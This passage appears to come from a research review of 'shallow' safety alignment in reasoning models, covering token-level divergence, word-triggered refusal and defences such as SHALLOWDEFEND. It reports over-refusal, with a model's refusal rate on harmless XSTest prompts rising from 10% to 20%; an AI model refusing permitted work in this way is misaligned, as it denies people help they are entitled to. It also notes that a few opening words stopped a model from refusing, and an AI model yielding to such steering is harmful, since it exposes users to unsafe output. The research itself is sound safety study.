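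Safety training can affect a reasoning model's output well past the first tokens. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) and *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) each present a training method for reasoning models and measure how much the trained model diverges from the original at every token. On safety prompts, the divergence stayed high far into the output with both methods. With two older methods that *DeShortcut-Align* tested for comparison, it was low throughout or declined steadily.

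### Two meanings of "shallow"

Qi and colleagues use "shallow" to mean that training has changed the probabilities of only the first few output tokens. The word could also describe refusal that depends on a prompt's vocabulary or grammar instead of its harm, but the first kind of shallowness does not imply the second. The whole prompt passes through every layer before the model assigns a probability to its first output token, so that prediction can depend on anything the model has computed about the request.

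Imagine two models trained from the same base model. One refuses harmful requests, however they are worded, and the other refuses any request that contains the word "kill". When either model refuses, it raises the probability of "I" as its first token from 0.02 to 0.98, and afterwards it predicts exactly what the base model would. If all other openings keep their relative probabilities, then on the question "How do I kill a person?" both models have

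$$D_1 = 0.98 \ln\frac{0.98}{0.02} + 0.02 \ln\frac{0.02}{0.98} \approx 3.7$$

at the first token and zero at every later one. Their divergence curves are identical, although one model responds to harm and the other to a word. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to change the prompt, for example by asking about killing a Python process.

A model could also differ from its base model at every output token and still refuse only in response to a word. For example, it could learn to write long, carefully tailored refusals whenever a prompt contains "kill".

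Kwon's results show the first property without the second, at least for vocabulary. A few opening words were enough to stop Qwen2.5-1.5B from refusing, yet the same model did not need alarming words to refuse harmful prompts. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, likewise cautions that the evidence for shallow alignment does not show that training after pretraining changes only style.

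The two properties may still be connected through training. Kim and Kim's experiments suggested that when every refusal in the training data starts with the same phrase, a superficial cue can be enough to trigger it.

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SHALLOWDEFEND*, trained models to use the first tokens of each reply for a short assessment of the user's intent and an explicit decision to comply or refuse. In one version, the reward depended only on whether that decision was correct, provided that a reply followed. The harmless training conversations matched the harmful ones in form and length, so the models could not use either to tell them apart. Training changed the models mainly in this opening passage, and the share of safe replies from Llama 3.1 8B in multi-turn tests rose from 60% to 90%. But even with an explicit assessment of intent, its refusal rate on XSTest's safe prompts, which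 sound dangerous but are harmless, rose from 10% to 20%.
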